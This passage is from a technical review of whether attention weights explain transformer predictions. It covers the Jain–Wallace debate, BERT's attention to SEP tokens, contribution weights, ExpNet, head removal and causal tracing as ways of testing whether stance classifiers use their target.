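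In later layers, the vector at the position of "Bush" also contains information from the rest of the tweet and from the target, so a weight on that position is not a weight on the word alone.

### The debate over attention as explanation

This mixing was central to a dispute that began in 2019, mostly about older networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers that read a text word by word in both directions with a recurrent network, then apply a single attention step to the resulting vectors. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

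"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output changes for a very small change to each word's input. In one of its datasets, SNLI, the attention was over the words of the premise and depended on the hypothesis. The comparison used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ on SNLI was between 0.36 and 0.42, depending on the label. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.53 and 0.59, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the recurrent network's mixing of words lowers the agreement.

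Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Different weights that emphasised "was" gave practically the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the attention weight of one item to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. In models that apply attention to the sentences of a document, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the label for only about 9% to 14% of documents, partly because several sentences often support the same label. They also removed items one after another until the label changed. In 10 of 16 models, ordering the removals by gradient took fewer removals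 than ordering them by attention weight for more than half of the test examples.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that some of the datasets were unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's predictions. They retrained the classifiers with equal attention weights on all words. On a set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learned weights added little to performance there. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

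Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each example, bypassing the part of the network that computes them. A trained network might never produce such weights. They therefore trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal ones and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter for the task, although the alternative weights worked just as well on the anaemia dataset, one of the four tested.

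Most of these experiments used single texts, and *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) warns that their negative conclusions may not carry over to tasks such as language inference. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a failed attempt to train language inference and question answering models with attention weights that differed from the originals. Attention may therefore be less arbitrary when a model has to compare two texts, as stance classifiers do. However, the failure of one training method is weak evidence, and Jain and Wallace did find alternative weights for individual SNLI examples.

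### Where BERT's attention goes

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran pre-trained BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two SEP tokens. If attention had been spread evenly, those tokens would have received about 1.6%.

Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to SEP when its function doesn't apply. The softmax forces each token to distribute a total weight of 1, even when the input contains nothing relevant to that function. For example, one head in layer 8 connects direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and in that head, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. Gradients support this explanation, since from layer 5 onward, slightly changing the weight on SEP hardly affects how well BERT predicts masked words.

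Using almost the same data, Kobayashi and colleagues found that SEP can receive so much attention with so little effect because its transformed vectors are short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP but only −0.06 for ordinary words, so a large weight on a word doesn't imply a short or a long vector. The lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

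Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights were not consistently smaller. If this is also true after fine-tuning, attention weights would tend to understate how much a rare company name such as "Humana" contributes and overstate how much a common aspect word such as "food" does.

Attention on SEP makes the target's share look small even if the model doesn't neglect the target. For example, an input of 30 tokens might include two SEP tokens and two target tokens. If the SEP tokens receive half of the attention and the other 28 tokens share the rest equally, the target gets 0.5 × 2/28, or 3.6%. Comparing the average weight of a target token with that of a tweet token would be fairer, and comparing their contributions would be fairer still.

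Fine-tuning changes the attention weights but doesn't make them easier to interpret. According to *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, CLS attends most to SEP in the last layer after fine-tuning on most of the tasks tested. Many studies leave SEP out of the analysis, but *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cautions against this because such tokens may affect the predictions and their functions are still poorly understood.

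Xu, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Pre-trained BERT for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, looked for attention between aspects and opinions. They continued BERT's pre-training on more than 20 gigabytes of Amazon and Yelp reviews, then examined its attention on labelled laptop and restaurant reviews. They found that only two to four of the 144 heads, all in the middle layers, connect an aspect with its opinion words or with context words that indicate an aspect, such as "has".

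BERT's pre-training task may explain why the model stores little information about an opinion at the position of the word the opinion is about. To predict the hidden word in "The [MASK] is clear", BERT can use "clear" to guess "screen". But "screen" is neither positive nor negative, so the task does little to train the model to store the opinion at that position.

Two to four heads may be enough to collect the opinion about an aspect, however. Xu and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment about an aspect from the vector at the aspect's position. It reached an F1 of 83%, so much of the opinion was available there even though few heads visibly collected it. Their BERT had never been trained on sentiment labels, and fine-tuning could strengthen these heads or give others the same function. Xu and colleagues also give no numerical criterion for identifying such heads,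 so another researcher might count a different number.

### Removing tokens by weight and by contribution

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify important tokens better than attention weights do. They used four language models with seven or eight billion parameters, including LLaMA-3.1-8B, on maths problems and educational web pages. In every head, they ranked the tokens by their average contribution to later positions. They then set the transformed vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text. If a ranking is good, zeroing the highest-ranked tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and zeroing the lowest-ranked tokens should raise it only a little.

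They compared four rankings: by attention weight alone, by weight times vector length, by that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and by contribution weight. Contribution weights did best and attention weights worst, with one partial exception for DeepSeek-7B on the web pages.

Direction mattered more than length. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, for tokens other than the first, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution, weight times length explained 58%, and weight times cosine explained 83%. The measure that Kobayashi and colleagues use for BERT includes length but not direction, so it may also be inaccurate for many tokens.

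The first token of a text plays a role in these models similar to that of SEP in BERT. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it received 70.8% of the attention and made 14.2% of the contribution. Cunningham and Cirone protected it and similar tokens from removal in the main experiment. When they allowed its removal, taking out the tokens with the largest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. The paper considers a ranking better if removing its top tokens does more damage, so this result would count in favour of attention weights. The advantage of contribution weights therefore holds for tokens with content, the ones that matter for targets.

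The collapse also suggests that a token can receive most of the attention, contribute little by this measure, and still be necessary. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shortened the first token's vector in LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. They found that this vector points away from those of the other tokens, and they think it cancels the combined effect of many small, irrelevant weights. If SEP has a similar function in BERT, attending to it may not be quite the same as doing nothing. Their experiments all used text-generating models, but the formula would also apply to BERT.

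### Learning which words matter from attention

The strongest evidence that BERT's attention weights contain usable information comes from *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026). Mihaila fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and trained ExpNet, a small network with one hidden layer of 16 units, to predict which words people would mark as the reason for the label. For each token, ExpNet receives the attention weights from CLS to the token and from the token to CLS in each of the twelve heads of BERT's last layer, 24 numbers in all. Mihaila always trained ExpNet on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

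The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the words people marked. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, which sums the products of the weights along all indirect routes.

| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average attention weight, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
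| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet with weights from CLS only | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet with weights to CLS only | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

ExpNet beat the average attention weight on all three tasks, so averaging the heads evidently loses information. On grammatical errors, the average weight did worse than a random choice. Part of ExpNet's lead may come from the scoring, because ExpNet could vary how many words it marked in each text, while the competing methods had to mark a fixed number. On a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the tasks.

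Attention weights can also match the words people mark without showing which words BERT relied on. People mark the words that justify the label to them, and BERT may have reached the label by other means. In BERT's last layer, the weights from ordinary tokens to CLS can't influence the prediction, because they affect only those tokens' vectors, which the classifier discards. Yet the last row of the table shows that, for hate speech, the version of ExpNet based on these weights predicted the marked words better than any other version did.

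ExpNet's tasks all have a single text as input. To adapt the method to stance, one could train a similar network on the results of replacement tests instead of human markings, to predict from the attention weights whether replacing the target would change the label. If the network succeeded on new tweets, attention weights would provide a quick way to detect reliance on the target, even if no simple rule could detect it from the weights.

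Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, offer a mathematical reason why attention should favour words that predict the label. They analyse a classifier with one attention step and two labels:

f(X) = Σᵢ exp(p·xᵢ)(xᵢ·v) / Σᵢ exp(p·xᵢ)

The vectors xᵢ represent the tokens, p represents CLS, v is a fixed output vector, and the sign of f decides the label. Each word has a score, which is the number of times it occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. The paper proves that after one step of training, each word's vector has moved along v roughly in proportion to its score. The vector p is then trained on simplified data in which each text contains exactly one predictive word. If the direction of p converges, CLS gives these predictive words the largest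 weights.

A target that occurs equally often with both labels gets a count of zero and is "irrelevant" in this theory, even if the label depends on it. Suppose one tweet supports Bush and another supports Trump, and the data pair each with both names as targets. The correct label is positive if the names match and negative if they don't. The denominator of f is always positive, so the label depends on the numerator, which is the sum of a part from the tweet and a part from the target. Call these parts a₁ and a₂ for the tweets and b₁ and b₂ for the targets. Correct labels would require

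a₁ + b₁ > 0 and a₂ + b₂ > 0, but a₁ + b₂ < 0 and a₂ + b₁ < 0

The first two sums add up to more than zero and the last two to less than zero, but both totals equal a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so this is impossible. A classifier with only one such attention step can't learn the task, whatever its weights. BERT can, because tweet and target tokens can combine in earlier layers before CLS attends to them. The theory therefore doesn't cover the cases in which a stance classifier most needs its target, and in those cases the direct weight from CLS to the target's name may reveal little.

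### Removing heads and blocking attention

Researchers can also intervene inside a trained network to see which parts a prediction depends on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that remove whole attention heads. The simplest method sets a head's output to zero and measures how far accuracy falls, which takes 144 tests for the smaller BERT, one for each head. Most heads contributed little. Because an output of zero may be unlike what the later layers received in training, some researchers instead substitute the head's average output over a dataset. Others train an on/off switch for each head, with a penalty for every head that stays on.

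A small drop in performance after removing one head is as ambiguous as a small drop after masking the target. If two heads have the same function, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both lowers performance a lot. BERT has 10,296 pairs of heads to test, and larger groups could matter too.

A large drop doesn't show that the model uses the target either, because the head may carry other information. A better test would be to run the replacement test with and without the head. If exchanging "Donald Trump" for "Jeb Bush" changes far fewer predictions when the head is removed, the head probably helps the model use the target. Xu and colleagues didn't remove the heads they found, but one could test the heads of a fine-tuned classifier this way.

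Blocking attention is more specific. The experimenter replaces chosen attention scores with minus infinity before the softmax, so that the corresponding weights become zero. If a token had given the share s of its attention to the target, its other weights grow by the factor

1 / (1 − s)

Removing a 3.6% share of the attention and rescaling the rest raises the other weights by less than 4%. Removing a 50% share doubles them, which may produce activations unlike those the network saw in training. Cunningham and Cirone's method of setting vectors to zero leaves the other weights unchanged but removes part of the usual output.

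Serrano and Smith's removal test is a form of blocking in a single layer. In BERT, the result depends on which tokens the experimenter cuts off from the target:

| Attention to the target blocked in every layer | How the target can still affect the label |
|---|---|
| From CLS | Through tweet tokens and SEP |
| From CLS and the tweet | Through SEP |
| From all tokens outside the target | Only through its length, which shifts the position of the final SEP |

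If blocking attention to the target from CLS alone changed few of a stance classifier's labels, but blocking it from the tweet's tokens as well changed many, the classifier would be using the target mainly through the tweet's tokens. The small attention weight from CLS to the target would then understate how much the classifier depends on the target. Blocking attention to the target from all tokens outside it is close to deleting the target, except that its positions remain, so it shares the weaknesses of test-time masking.

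### Tracing a prediction through the layers

Causal tracing asks where in the network the information behind a prediction is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Model Editing for LLM-based Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification*, applied it to Llama-2-7b, which they had first adapted to the task. The method uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a review and an aspect, and the experimenter records the vector of every token after every layer.
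2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors, so that the model tends to give the wrong sentiment.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the clean vector of one token after one layer.

If P is the probability of the correct sentiment in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

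For example, if the probability is 0.9 without noise, 0.2 with noise, and 0.6 with noise and one vector restored, the total effect is 0.7 and the indirect effect is 0.4. Restoring that vector therefore recovers 57% of the probability lost to the noise.

Li and colleagues averaged the indirect effect over 400 examples, keeping only those that the model got right in the clean run and wrong in the corrupted one. Restoring the aspect's tokens had a particularly large effect in the middle layers, and they highlight layers 10 to 15 of 32. So the information that decides the sentiment passes through the aspect's position well before the last layer, and an analysis of the last layer's attention weights could miss it.

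This doesn't quite show that the model uses the aspect to choose the right opinion. The noise covers all the tokens, including the opinion words. By the middle layers, the clean vector at the aspect's position may already contain the opinion from the rest of the review, so restoring that vector would restore the opinion as well as the aspect. The same could happen in a review with only one aspect, where a model doesn't need to know which aspect to judge.

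Li and colleagues also fine-tuned only layers 10 to 15 of the model, partly by changing the vectors at the aspect's position. This gave an average accuracy of 87.6% on four kinds of review, compared with 86.5% for LoRA, a widely used parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, applied to all layers. But when they changed the vectors at a random word in the middle of the input instead, accuracy fell only slightly. Successful training at the aspect's position is therefore weak evidence that the position is special. The choice of word may have mattered so little because their method also adjusts the output matrices of the attention layers, which affect every position.

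The results carry over to BERT only in part. In Llama-2, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, and the model produces its answer from the last one. In "The fajitas were great", the word "fajitas" can't attend to "great", although a later mention of the aspect in the instructions could. In BERT, both mentions can attend to the whole review from the first layer, and the label is predicted from the CLS token at the start of the input. BERT might therefore collect the opinion in different places. If depth scales proportionally, layers 10 to 15 of Llama-2's 32 correspond to about layers 4 to 6 of BERT's 12, but it may not. The heads that Xu and colleagues found in BERT's middle layers are consistent with this correspondence, though their model wasn't trained on sentiment labels.

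Causal tracing would also work on a fine-tuned BERT. To test whether the classifier uses its target, the experimenter could replace "Donald Trump" with "Jeb Bush" in the target slot instead of adding noise, and leave the tweet unchanged. The total effect would then be the change in the probability of "against" after the swap, which directly measures reliance on the target. Restoring the original run's vectors, one position and layer at a time, would show where information about Trump passes from the target slot to the tweet's tokens and to CLS. The two names should have the same number of tokens so that positions match across the two runs.
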